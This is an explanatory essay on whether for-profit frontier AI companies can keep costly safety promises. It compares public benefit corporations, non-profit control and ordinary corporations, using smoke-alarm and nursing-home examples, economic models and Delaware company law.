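# Ethical commitments in for-profit AI companies and the case for non-profit control

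## The question, the two claims and the legal forms

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI build frontier models, meaning AI models among the most capable at the time of their release. Such companies often promise to put safety or the public good ahead of their own gain. An ethical commitment is a stated promise to act, or refrain from acting, for the good of others even when the company loses money or position as a result. Two of the four companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have written a public purpose into their charters, the documents that set out what a corporation is for and how it runs. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, "benefits all of humanity", and Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation,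 the Anthropic legal structure?*

The same companies compete for customers, raise very large sums from investors and make their owners rich. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* puts the valuation above $1 trillion. Whether such a company can keep an ethical commitment once it becomes expensive depends on money and law as much as on character. This raises the question of who should have the final say over a powerful technology if founders and investors should not.

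### Two claims

The claim against the company is that a firm led by founders and funded by investors cannot be ethical in the relevant sense, because it will behave well only as long as doing so is profitable. *AI companies are just companies*, a comment article in the Financial Times, makes the claim bluntly. It argues that AI companies will seek the highest returns the law allows, and that when profit conflicts with a company's own principles, profit "will win every time". It sees nothing to regret in this, since corporate capitalism exists to produce that outcome and profit and the common good usually coincide anyway.

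Toner and McCauley (2024), two former directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, make a more careful claim. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, they concluded from their time there that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One company that keeps one expensive promise refutes the "every time" claim but not this one, because a safeguard that usually works can still be unreliable. Only a series of kept promises would count against Toner and McCauley's claim, preferably across several companies and at rising cost, and even then a larger temptation might come later.

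In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) reasoned from incentives to a different conclusion, arguing that companies are better suited than governments to solve AI's collective action problems and that their incentives push them to do so in a way that serves society. Both sides can agree that companies behave well when it is profitable, but disagree about how often the profitable course will differ from the safe one.

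Advocates of non-profit control claim that a board with a public mission and no stake in profit is a safer guardian of a powerful technology than founders are. The fullest statement of this claim is *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, non-profit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed a plan to remove OpenAI from its non-profit's control. The signatories argued that directors of a non-profit must put its purpose first, even if that means never making a profit, so they lack the usual reason to compromise it. They added that if directors compromise it anyway, they can be sued on the public's behalf by a state attorney general, the US state official who enforces the purposes to which charitable assets are legally bound.

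"Safer" is a comparison, so the claim can be true even if a non-profit board sometimes fails, provided founders fail more often or worse. Either claim can also be true without the other. Toner and McCauley accept the claim against the company, but they served on the kind of board that the open letter defends and concluded that the experiment "didn't work". They want governments to regulate instead.

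### What "ethical" can mean

Suppose a small company makes smoke alarms and promises not to sell any model until an independent laboratory has tested it. If its alarms all work, the company does no harm, and some people would call it ethical for that alone, even if the alarms work because the engineers were lucky or because faulty alarms would drive buyers away. Now suppose a rival rushes out an untested alarm, and the company keeps its promise even though waiting for the laboratory loses it half a year's sales. If the people in charge waited because they thought it wrong to gamble with customers' lives, the company has perhaps also acted for moral reasons.

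Cases can test only one of these three senses, keeping a promise at a cost. Harmlessness from luck or self-interest fits both claims equally well, since even the harshest critics expect companies to behave well when it is profitable. Moral reasons are hard to observe, and a company gains by professing them whether or not anyone there holds them. A costly promise leaves a record of what the company promised, what keeping the promise would cost and whether the company kept it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Sarah Kreps, the director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that "the real test" comes if and when public benefit becomes costly. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that investors test this by finding out whether the authority to pause a model's release survives a missed revenue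 target.

Philosophers dispute whether a company can have moral reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* surveys the debate. Peter French and others think a company can be a moral agent because it has internal procedures for making decisions and acts intentionally through them. Christian List and Philip Pettit add that a firm's decisions can differ from those of its members, which makes the firm an agent in its own right, able to make choices based on values.

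Some philosophers, such as Manuel Velasquez, deny that a company can be responsible for what it does, because the people inside it bring about all its actions and are therefore the ones responsible. David Rönnegard argues that responsibility requires the capacity to form intentions, which companies lack, and Amy Sepinwall makes the same argument about the capacity for emotion.

We can test whether a company keeps costly promises without settling the dispute over whether corporations have minds. In the smoke-alarm example, we can check whether the company sold the untested model or held it back.

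### Four legal forms

Suppose the alarm maker starts as an ordinary corporation. Its shareholders elect the directors, who owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. The directors still have room to keep the testing promise. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, notes that even scholars who think the law of Delaware, the legal home of most large listed US companies, puts shareholders first agree that boards have wide latitude to protect other people, as long as they maintain that doing so serves shareholders in the long run. So the alarm maker's directors can wait for the laboratory and justify the delay as an investment in the brand.

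They can also drop the promise the next morning, and company law gives customers no way to hold them to it. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, and the words, as Ortutay observes, had no legal force. (How far courts treat profit as a company's purpose is a separate matter.)

The alarm maker could become a public benefit corporation, or PBC, with a charter that names fewer deaths from house fires as its public benefit. A PBC is still a for-profit company and can pay dividends. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. The statute assigns no weights to these interests. A decision satisfies the directors' duty if it is informed, disinterested, and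 not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

That standard is lenient in both directions. Directors who hold the new alarm back for testing are safe from a shareholder who wanted the sales, and directors who discuss the lost sales properly and then skip the test are probably safe too, at least if a sensible person could defend the risk. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by directors without a conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, and owning shares in the company does not by itself create such a conflict. In *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, compares PBC status to a workout buddy. You are more likely to turn up at the gym if a friend is waiting, but nothing requires you to.

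Only shareholders can enforce the board's duty to balance the competing interests. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so a family whose alarm fails cannot sue over how the board balanced them. At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards by which it measures progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

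Shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough where that is less than 2%. Shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary corporation need no minimum holding, as a legal text on Open Casebook points out, so a PBC is harder to challenge in this respect. In an unlisted PBC worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion. Once the same company lists its shares, the threshold falls to $2 million, or 0.0002%, which a modest fund or a well-financed campaign group could buy. For a very large listed PBC, the holding requirement is therefore a minor obstacle compared with the lenient standard.

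Courts have settled little of this, and CNA reports very few cases on PBC law. In one, a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a PBC up for sale need not accept the highest reasonable price. Under that ruling, the alarm maker's board could refuse an offer of double the company's value from a rival that planned to end the testing.

A PBC can also give up its status. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required two-thirds of the voting stock to approve an ordinary corporation's conversion into a PBC, but the current code no longer contains that rule. Leaving takes an ordinary majority vote to amend the charter, unless the charter requires more. Dammann collected the charters of all nineteen PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies still looking for a business to buy. All were Delaware corporations. Only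 four required more than an ordinary majority to give up PBC status, although thirteen of the other fifteen had supermajority rules protecting other parts of their charters. Dammann suspects inexperience among the law firms more than bad faith, since firms with more experience of PBC listings tended to write stronger charters. The sample is tiny because few PBCs are publicly traded. Even in late 2026, fewer than two dozen of the thousands in the United States had listed shares.

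A non-profit has a public purpose and may earn a surplus from selling alarms, but it has no owners to receive that surplus. The law forbids it to pay the surplus to those who control it, a rule lawyers call the non-distribution constraint. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* quotes law professors who treat this constraint as the dividing line between a non-profit and a PBC, and who say a non-profit's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose. If the alarm maker were a non-profit and made $1 million, it would have to spend the money on cheaper alarms, more testing or something else that prevents deaths from fire. The drawback is that a non-profit has no shares to sell, so it must fund its growth through sales, gifts and loans.

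The fourth form is meant to raise capital from investors while keeping the non-profit's purpose. The alarm non-profit sets up a company that can pay dividends, lets investors buy most of the shares, and keeps the power to appoint the company's directors. The non-profit's own directors still owe a duty to its purpose when they use this power, and the attorney general can act if they misuse it. OpenAI adopted a structure of this type in 2019, after deciding that it needed more money than donors and lenders would supply.

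Much depends on whether the non-profit can actually direct a company that has the staff, the revenue and the information. In a letter about OpenAI, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that the non-profit had ended up "under the control of For-Profit OpenAI". If that can happen, a non-profit's legal power to appoint directors gives it less control than it seems to.

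### Who owns, who votes and who appoints

In a simple company, the people who own the most shares cast the most votes and so choose the directors. A charter can separate ownership, votes and the power to choose directors. Say the alarm maker has 100 shares. Investors hold 80 of them, with one vote each. The founders hold 20, with ten votes each, which gives them 200 of the 280 votes. The charter also lets an independent trust, which owns no shares, appoint three of the five directors, while the shareholders elect the other two.

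| | Share of dividends | Share of votes | Directors chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 80% | 29% | 0 |
| Founders | 20% | 71% | 2 |
| Trust | 0% | 0% | 3 |

The investors own most of this company but choose none of its directors. The founders have founder control, meaning voting rights that let them decide shareholder votes, such as those on a merger or a new charter, whatever share of the company they own. The trust is an outside guardian, a body with no financial stake that holds a legal power over the company. Its appointees have a majority on the board, which votes on whether to sell the untested alarm.

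Arrangements like these are common among listed PBCs. Dammann found shares with unequal votes in nine of the nineteen, and notes that these shares protect the public benefit only while the founders support it. At Anthropic, a trust can elect most of the board and the founders choose the rest. We therefore can't tell much about who could stop a dangerous product just from knowing that a company is a PBC or that investors own most of it.

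### Five questions for every case

Five questions connect what a company did to the two claims: what it promised, who could enforce the promise, what the company gave up by keeping it, what happened, and what else could explain the outcome.

Whether anyone can tell that a company broke a promise depends on how the promise is worded. If a company promises "no sale before an independent test", a sale without one breaks the promise on a known date. It is much harder to tell when a company has failed in a mission to benefit humanity. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the meaning of socially responsible AI "just really contestable" in *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. Enforcement also requires someone who has the legal right to act and a reason to use it. A shareholder who profits from the breach has that right but no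 reason to use it.

What a company gives up to keep a promise is the hardest factor to measure fairly. A critic can always argue afterwards that the gain in reputation made up for the loss, and then no evidence could ever count in the company's favour. Companies, meanwhile, have an interest in exaggerating their sacrifices. The fairest measure is probably what the decision-makers could expect to lose when they made the decision.

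Allbirds, a shoe company, shows how the questions work together. While still private, it became a PBC and promised to balance its shareholders' interests against environmental conservation, a promise only shareholders could enforce. In 2026, after a long fall in its share price, the company left footwear for AI computing infrastructure, gave up its PBC status and announced that it would now operate in its stockholders' best interests without that balancing. On its face this supports the claim against the company, because the commitment lasted until money ran short and was then removed by a charter change. But the shoe business was failing anyway, and a non-profit shoemaker might well have had to close too, though its remaining assets would have stayed tied to conservation.

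A good outcome under a non-profit board may not be due to the legal form either. Founders who choose a form that bars them from taking the profits may be unusually scrupulous to begin with, and might have kept their promises in an ordinary corporation.

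## Why competition, investors and company law may defeat an ethical commitment

According to the argument against for-profit control, competition makes even scrupulous founders' ethical commitments expensive to keep, investors and staff lose patience with the expense, company law favours shareholders, and the founders then talk themselves into giving way. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

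### Competition

Baumol and Batey Blackman (1992), in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue*, propose that perfect competition encourages firms to make lower-quality products. In a perfectly competitive market, many firms sell the same thing and none can charge more than the going price. If the alarm maker's rivals can produce an alarm for $100, including the return their investors need, competition will hold the price there. Independent testing adds $5 per alarm, so a firm that keeps its promise to test will either sell nothing at $105 or lose $5 on every alarm it sells at $100. If it sells a million alarms a year at $100 and has $20 million in reserve, it will run out of money in four years.

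Change one assumption at a time and the result changes:

| Situation | Price | Firm's unit cost | Profit per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm tests, rivals do not | $100 | $105 | −$5 |
| Customers pay $6 more for a tested alarm | $106 | $105 | $1 |
| Firm tests and has an $8 cost lead | $100 | $97 | $3 |
| A common rule makes every firm test | $105 | $105 | $0 |

If customers will pay $6 more for a tested alarm, the test is a good investment. Keeping the promise then costs the company nothing, so it isn't evidence of ethics in the sense that matters here. But customers also have to be able to tell a tested alarm from an untested one, and they have less reason to pay if the fire would burn down somebody else's house. Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as those from weapons it helps make, would fall on people who never bought the product.

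A minority of customers who care may not be enough. Suppose $60 of the $100 is each alarm's share of design and factory costs, and only one buyer in five will pay extra for testing. A firm that serves only those buyers spreads the same fixed cost over a fifth of the sales, so each alarm's share rises to $300. Frontier models have this cost structure because training a model costs the same however many people use it.

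A firm with a lead over its rivals can afford to keep a promise that requires a real sacrifice, but only while the lead lasts. The firm in the third row could earn $8 an alarm without testing but accepts $3. If rivals cut its lead to $4, it would lose $1 on each sale.

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains why a firm may drop its promise while it can still afford to keep it. He treats ethical conduct as a normal good, something people buy more of as they get richer. When rivals cut costs through conduct that society condemns, prices fall, which lowers the owner's income and makes her less willing to pay for ethics. For example, an owner might make $12 an alarm before testing and be willing to give up at most half of that for safety. Testing costs $5 an alarm, so she tests. If her rivals' shortcuts then bring the market price down by $4, her profit before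 testing falls to $8 and her limit to $4. She stops testing, although she would still make $3 an alarm if she continued.

Shleifer uses this reasoning to explain the spread of child labour and of bribes that reduce import tariffs. Blaming greed for these practices overlooks how little choice competition leaves. He also gives the example of universities, which compete for staff and students and take up commercial sport, commercial research and online courses to pay for both, even though many are non-profits. This matters for the case for non-profit control because a ban on paying out profits does not remove the need for revenue. However, the paper is a theoretical argument with illustrations and does not measure how often competition has this effect.

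The same theory implies that firms with money to spare can afford better conduct. Shleifer thinks moral persuasion works best on competitors such as the wealthiest universities and Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand. Market power, which economists usually count as a defect, can therefore help a firm keep an ethical commitment despite competition. The market for frontier models has few sellers and is far from perfect competition. But a company with few rivals can still have nothing to spare if it spends everything it earns on building the next model.

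Shleifer is hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct. This argument is reasonable for child labour, where later generations can benefit from the change, but it is much less reassuring for a technology whose worst failures might be irreversible.

A common rule protects the ethical firm without requiring generous customers or a lead, but someone has to enforce it. A rival that secretly skips the test still saves $5 an alarm. If inspectors catch one untested alarm in ten, the fine for each one caught has to exceed $50 to make cheating unprofitable. Shleifer expects governments with weak enforcement to fail to stop such cheating. Rivals abroad also make common rules harder to maintain. In his lecture *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test*, Strine (2025), a former Chief Justice of Delaware, argued that Washington's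 retreat from AI regulation puts pressure on the European Union to weaken its own rules to avoid handicapping its companies.

Several writers who apply the argument to AI call for such a rule. Sigal Samuel's *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically* (Vox, 2024) argued that even Anthropic could not be the good company it was meant to be unless government changed the industry's incentives. Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew lessons from that year's turmoil at OpenAI. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his view that a safety-minded board could not "pull the plug" on AI that had already become uncontrollable. He thinks good governance can help during a transition, but that only governments can manage catastrophic risk in the long term.

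Strine argues that without strong legal boundaries the resolve of well-meaning leaders "inevitably erodes" once shareholders demand that they keep up with less scrupulous rivals. He cites tobacco, leaded petrol, opioids and other products whose makers did great harm before regulators caught up. These cases show that unregulated industries can behave very badly, but they are weaker evidence that good resolve inevitably erodes, because he does not show that the companies had ever made a costly promise to behave well.

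### Investors and staff with shares

A firm that loses $5 on each alarm can carry on for as long as somebody covers the loss. Companies that build frontier models have raised money repeatedly, and each round gives a new investor the chance to ask for different terms. Even if no investor is especially ruthless, and each round carries only a 10% chance that the company trades away its commitment for the money, the chance that the commitment survives eight rounds is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

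The calculation assumes that the funding rounds are independent, which may be too pessimistic. A company that has turned down one investor's terms will tend to attract others who can accept its commitment. When investors compete to invest, the founders set the terms. The risk is greatest when the company needs money urgently and few investors are offering it.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes how venture capitalists tend to buy preferred stock, which pays out before ordinary shares if the company is sold or closed, and often take seats on the board. Because their funds rely on one or two very large successes to make up for many failures, they have an incentive to encourage risk.

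OpenAI tried to limit this incentive by capping its investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment. The chapter calculates that Microsoft, with $13 billion invested, could have received $1.3 trillion before reaching such a cap. Despite this high cap, OpenAI later argued that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of artificial general intelligence.

But the chapter mainly argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. It takes the term "amoral drift" in its title from the economists Hart and Zingales (2017), who used it in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments over time. They attributed this drift to pressure from shareholders and takeover bids, while the chapter attributes it to pressure from employees and suppliers who own part of the company, whom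 it calls "superstakeholders". An ordinary investor can complain or sell, but engineers can leave and a cloud provider can cut off the computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work.

Owning shares also changes what staff want. An engineer who lives on her salary mainly needs the company to survive, which makes her cautious. If she also holds $2 million in shares, a safety delay that cuts the share price by 10% costs her $200,000. In early 2024 OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, nearly three times the $29 billion of the year before.

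The chapter presents this as a speculative explanation for why the staff threatened to leave when the non-profit board dismissed Altman in 2023. Employees could also have made the threat because they thought the board was wrong, or because they trusted Altman more than they trusted the directors. The incentive is clear, but the threat alone doesn't show how much it contributed.

As a remedy, the chapter considers making the number of shares employees receive depend on safety results. Somebody then has to measure safety, and a board that is drifting from the ethical commitment could set easy targets. Such awards also typically pay out after three years, whereas harm from research might appear decades later.

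The chapter also discusses two kinds of unusual debt. With one, the company need not repay its lenders if it meets its social goals. The other is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes existing shareholders. Either would give profit-minded staff a financial reason to defend the mission, and would raise cash to pay people who would otherwise want shares. But few investors will lend on such terms, at least in the amounts that AI companies need.

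A mission can also save a company money. If wages make up $60 of the alarm's $100 cost, and staff will accept 10% less to work for a firm that tests, the firm saves $6 on wages and spends $5 on the test. It could keep its promise and come out $1 ahead. Staff who joined for the mission can also defend it by leaving or threatening to leave. This reply is strongest where talent is scarce, as it is in AI, but scarcity also strengthens the opposing effect, because rivals can offer staff more money. The reply is weaker if the company hires thousands of people who came mainly for the shares.

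### What company law forbids

Milton Friedman's 1970 article in the New York Times Magazine is the best-known defence of the view that companies should pursue profit. In a passage quoted by Hart and Zingales, Friedman says executives work for the owners and should run the business as the owners wish. He assumes this will generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". Courts have required less of executives than Friedman did.

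The most cited case is Dodge v. Ford Motor Company, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and said he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop Ford's planned factory expansion, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

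In Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes (1986), the cosmetics company's directors had favoured one bidder partly to protect holders of the company's debt. Delaware's Supreme Court held that once the sale of a company is inevitable, its directors must seek the best price for shareholders. (As the 2026 ruling on public benefit corporations shows, a PBC's directors have more freedom here.)

eBay v. Newmark (2010) comes closest to the situation of a founder with a mission. Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, charged for very few of them. Its two controlling shareholders adopted a defensive plan against eBay, which owned a little over a quarter of the company, partly to protect the site's public-service culture after their deaths. A Delaware court struck the plan down. It held that directors of a for-profit corporation cannot defend a policy that openly aims not to maximise the company's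 value for its stockholders. It did not order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements.

Outside such situations, the business judgment rule gives directors wide latitude, because courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. The law restricts what directors of an ordinary corporation may say about their motives more than it restricts how they treat customers. The alarm maker's board is protected while it calls testing an investment in the brand, but not if it announces that testing is meant to cost shareholders money for no return, or if it accepts a lower price for the company from a buyer who promises to keep testing.

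Always defending testing as profitable still weakens the commitment somewhat, because it gives later boards a reason to stop testing as soon as it becomes unprofitable. Directors can also overestimate the legal risk. Hart and Zingales argue that boards think they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, and that this belief alone can produce drift.

Shareholders' votes probably matter more than their lawsuits. Even if the law lets directors keep a costly promise, shareholders can vote them out if most want the money. Strine welcomes AI companies' use of public benefit corporations, but warns that stockholders hold most of the power over who sits on the board. He suggests letting employees elect some directors, and creating board committees to track how the company makes its money and whom it affects.

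Hart and Zingales doubt that shareholders always want companies to maximize profit. They point out that people who own shares also buy electric cars and fair-trade coffee, and ask why these people would want their companies to behave less ethically than they do themselves. Friedman would answer that companies should make the money and let individuals give it away. That works for charity, since a shareholder can donate to the fire brigade as easily as a fire-alarm maker can. But it fails when the profit and the harm come from the same act, because shareholders cannot use their dividends to undo a fatal fire after an alarm fails.

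In their model, each shareholder gives some weight, λ, between 0 and 1, to harm the company does to others, provided she feels responsible for the decision. Suppose the alarm maker earns $100 million without testing and $95 million with it, and untested alarms cause $20 million of damage. A shareholder votes for testing if 95 is greater than 100 − 20λ, that is, if λ is above 0.25. The size of her holding doesn't matter, because it scales both sides of the comparison equally. So mildly conscientious shareholders would vote to pay for the test.

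The same shareholders might let a takeover succeed. A bidder who plans to stop testing offers $98 million for shares worth $95 million under the present policy. Someone with a tiny stake knows that her decision will not determine whether the bid succeeds, so she does not feel responsible, and she sells. If enough others reason the same way, the bidder wins. A board that foresees this may stop testing first to keep its independence. This is the original mechanism behind amoral drift, and it can operate even when most shareholders would have voted to keep testing.

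The result depends on how shareholders think about responsibility. According to ProMarket, it holds if they judge an act only by its consequences and nothing prevents hostile takeovers, but it changes if they follow Kant and act only on a rule they could want everybody to follow. Founders can block hostile bids with shares that carry extra votes, provisions in the charter, or a self-perpetuating board like that of a charitable foundation. Hart and Zingales (2022) report a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, in some cases pressing for actions that may lower a company's market value. This suggests that some conscientious shareholders exist outside the model, but not that they are a majority.

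A private AI company has few shareholders and little to fear from a hostile bid, so this mechanism matters mainly once the company lists its shares. Even then, investors may not be in control. *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (Governance Intelligence, 2026) describes work by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who find that investors in OpenAI and Anthropic do not have the final say over how management balances commercial aims against the mission. Fried and Reiter worry about unelected directors overriding shareholders. If their finding is right, a company's legal structure can allow it to resist investors, which weakens the claim that it must give in to them. The finding also leaves open who would correct the directors if they misjudged the mission.

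### Staying in the race

Competition can remove ethical firms from a market even if no founder changes her mind. If firms that test their alarms shrink and firms that skip the test grow, most alarms on sale will eventually be untested. A company can also lose its ethical commitment when its founders leave. Tow (2026), in *On Paul Ford's "Moral AI Companies"*, credits Ford's New York Times essay with the point that ethics do not scale once they leave the founder's head. Hart and Zingales treat a founder's eventual loss of control as certain.

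Founders who stay may instead persuade themselves to weaken the commitment. They usually start by reasoning that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it is better for a responsible company to be among the leaders. Anthropic, which in 2026 loosened its pledge to pause development, has long argued that serious safety research needs access to frontier models. To get that access, a company needs money, and to get the money it needs products that keep up with those of its rivals. Each concession can then seem necessary for the company to have any influence.

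Suppose the founders believe that the chance of disaster is 10% if a careless rival leads and 6% if they lead. Shortening their safety tests to keep up raises their figure to 7%, which is still better than 10%. A second concession raises it to 8% and a third to 9%. At each step they compare themselves with the rival and correctly conclude that they should stay in the race. By the third concession they have given up three-quarters of the benefit that justified founding the company.

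The founders also made these estimates themselves. If the rival's true figure was 8%, the company had stopped being the safer choice by the second concession, but the founders would find this hard to notice because their wealth depends on staying in the race. The company may also make its rivals hurry, which would increase the risk they pose and make the case for staying look stronger. The main reason to distrust the argument is that very little could happen that would convince the founders to stop.

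The argument may still sometimes be true, because a careful company that quits may leave the field to careless ones. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, examine the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will". In their model, intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their conduct by its consequences. They add that such competition may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and of non-profits, and that these may need protection. Both sides of this dispute place their hopes in organisations of these kinds.

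The philosopher Joseph Heath offers a different reply in *A Market Failures Approach to Business Ethics*. He accepts that firms in competition may pursue profit in ways that would be unattractive in private life, much as players in a sport may try to beat each other, because competition normally gives society better and cheaper goods. But he argues that this doesn't justify profiting from market failures, such as harm to bystanders or dangers that buyers cannot see. On this view, a firm cannot excuse selling an untested alarm by saying that its rivals do the same, even where the law allows it. A firm that accepts Heath's argument knows what it ought to do but still lacks the $5.

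A company can make its use of the racing argument easier to check by stating in advance, in terms an outsider could verify, which concession would make it stop, and by giving someone without shares the power to enforce that limit. Without such a limit, an outsider can hardly distinguish a company making painful but correct compromises from one simply pursuing profit.

### How strong the pressure is

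The pressure on a company to break an ethical commitment should be strongest when rivals are close behind, the people at risk are not its customers, it needs new money soon, its staff hold much of their wealth in its shares, and no enforceable rule binds its competitors. Companies that build frontier models often meet several of these conditions at once, so there is good reason to expect them to break promises, especially when their lead narrows or they are about to raise money.

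An ethical company is impossible only if no company ever has enough profit, patient investors, committed staff or protected votes to bear the cost of its promise. The alarm maker with an $8 lead can bear that cost, at least until its rivals catch up.

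## Hospitals, nursing homes and foundation-owned companies: the record of non-profit control outside AI

The pressures on the alarm maker all work through people who make money when it skips the test. In a non-profit, the non-distribution constraint removes much of that gain. Hospitals and nursing homes have operated as both for-profits and non-profits for decades, often in the same town, and in Denmark non-profit foundations control some of the country's largest companies. If removing the owners' gain changes how an organisation behaves, the change should be visible in these cases.

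### Why buyers might trust a non-profit

A family choosing a nursing home for a confused grandmother can't see how often staff will check on her at night, and she may be unable to tell them. The law professor Henry Hansmann, in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), called this problem contract failure, because a contract gives little protection to buyers who can't tell whether the seller kept it. He argued that such buyers prefer a non-profit because the non-distribution constraint, which bars it from paying out profits to those who control it, gives its managers less reason to cut corners. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, still call this the leading economic theory of why non-profit businesses exist. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) objects that the world has changed since Hansmann wrote. For example, families need the reassurance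 of non-profit status less if published ratings now let them compare homes.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned the idea into a model. It applies even when buyers can judge the quality of what they received, as long as no court can verify it. An entrepreneur chooses a legal form, collects the price, and then decides how good the service will be. Cutting quality saves money but also harms her in other ways, such as by damaging her reputation or troubling her conscience. In a for-profit firm she keeps the savings as income, but in a non-profit she can spend them only on perks such as better offices and longer holidays, which she values less than the same amount of cash.

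Suppose a nursing home promises each resident five hours of care a day. The first hour costs the home $5, and each further hour costs $10 more than the one before. Withholding an hour troubles the manager as much as losing $20 would. If she runs a non-profit, a dollar saved is worth 50 cents to her.

| Hour of care | Saving if withheld | Worth to a for-profit owner | Worth to a non-profit manager |
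|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5 | $5 | $2.50 |
| Second | $15 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Third | $25 | $25 | $12.50 |
| Fourth | $35 | $35 | $17.50 |
| Fifth | $45 | $45 | $22.50 |

The for-profit owner and the non-profit manager each withhold an hour whenever the saving is worth more than $20 to them, so the owner provides two hours and the manager provides four. Both break the promise, but the manager breaks it by less, even though they have the same conscience.

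In symbols, if q is quality, c(q) its cost, b the non-cash cost of each unit of quality withheld and d the value of a dollar of perquisites, the for-profit owner chooses the q at which c′(q) = b. The non-profit manager chooses the q at which d·c′(q) = b. Since d is below 1 and each unit of quality costs more than the last, she chooses the higher q. (The table corresponds to c(q) = 5q², b = 20 and d = 0.5.)

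This depends on d staying low, so the people in control must have no other way to take the money. Suppose the non-profit manager also owns the building and can raise the rent until she takes home 90 cents of each dollar saved. Withholding the third hour of care is now worth $22.50 to her, so she provides only two, as in the for-profit home. Glaeser and Shleifer worry about a different route, in which the founder collects the revenue as a non-profit and then converts the firm to a for-profit. They thought US law restricted such conversions well enough to make the commitment "pretty credible", though they admitted that some abuses occurred.

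The model also explains why a selfish entrepreneur might choose the restriction. Suppose families would pay $200 a day for the full five hours, deduct $36 for each hour they expect to go missing, and correctly predict how many hours each type of home will leave out. The for-profit home leaves out three hours, so it can charge $92. Subtracting $20 for care and $60 for the owner's conscience leaves her $12. The non-profit leaves out one hour, so it can charge $164, and it spends $80 on care. The $84 surplus is worth $42 to its manager, and subtracting $20 for her conscience leaves $22, so the entrepreneur does better with the non-profit. If families deducted only $10 an hour, she would get $35 from the non-profit and $90 from the for-profit, so she would choose the for-profit. At a deduction of $32, she would do equally well with either.

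Higher profits also make the for-profit form more attractive to her. If families would pay $300 for full care instead of $200, she would gain the whole $100 as a for-profit owner but only $50 worth of comfort as a non-profit manager, which reverses her choice even at the $36 deduction. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit. In their model, an entrepreneur who cares more about quality usually leans towards the non-profit form, so a good record at non-profits may partly reflect who founds them.

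*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, rejects the theory on the ground that poor quality also saves the manager work. A non-profit manager can't keep the money saved but can go home early, so both kinds of firm will cheat. Suppose, in our example, that each hour withheld also spares the manager effort worth $10. The non-profit then provides two hours instead of four, and the for-profit one instead of two. The objection greatly weakens the idea that a non-profit is trustworthy, but in this example the non-profit still provides an hour more than the for-profit. The objection matters less in practice where good service requires spending on wages rather than effort from managers, and in nursing it mostly requires wages.

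Glaeser himself raised another difficulty in a separate essay on non-profit governance. Non-profit boards rarely answer to anyone outside, so the best-placed staff tend to take over and run the organisation somewhat like a workers' cooperative. He saw clear signs of this in hospitals, museums, universities and the church, though they still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. His account therefore treats competition as the main check on non-profits, even though the case against companies sees it as the main threat to an ethical commitment.

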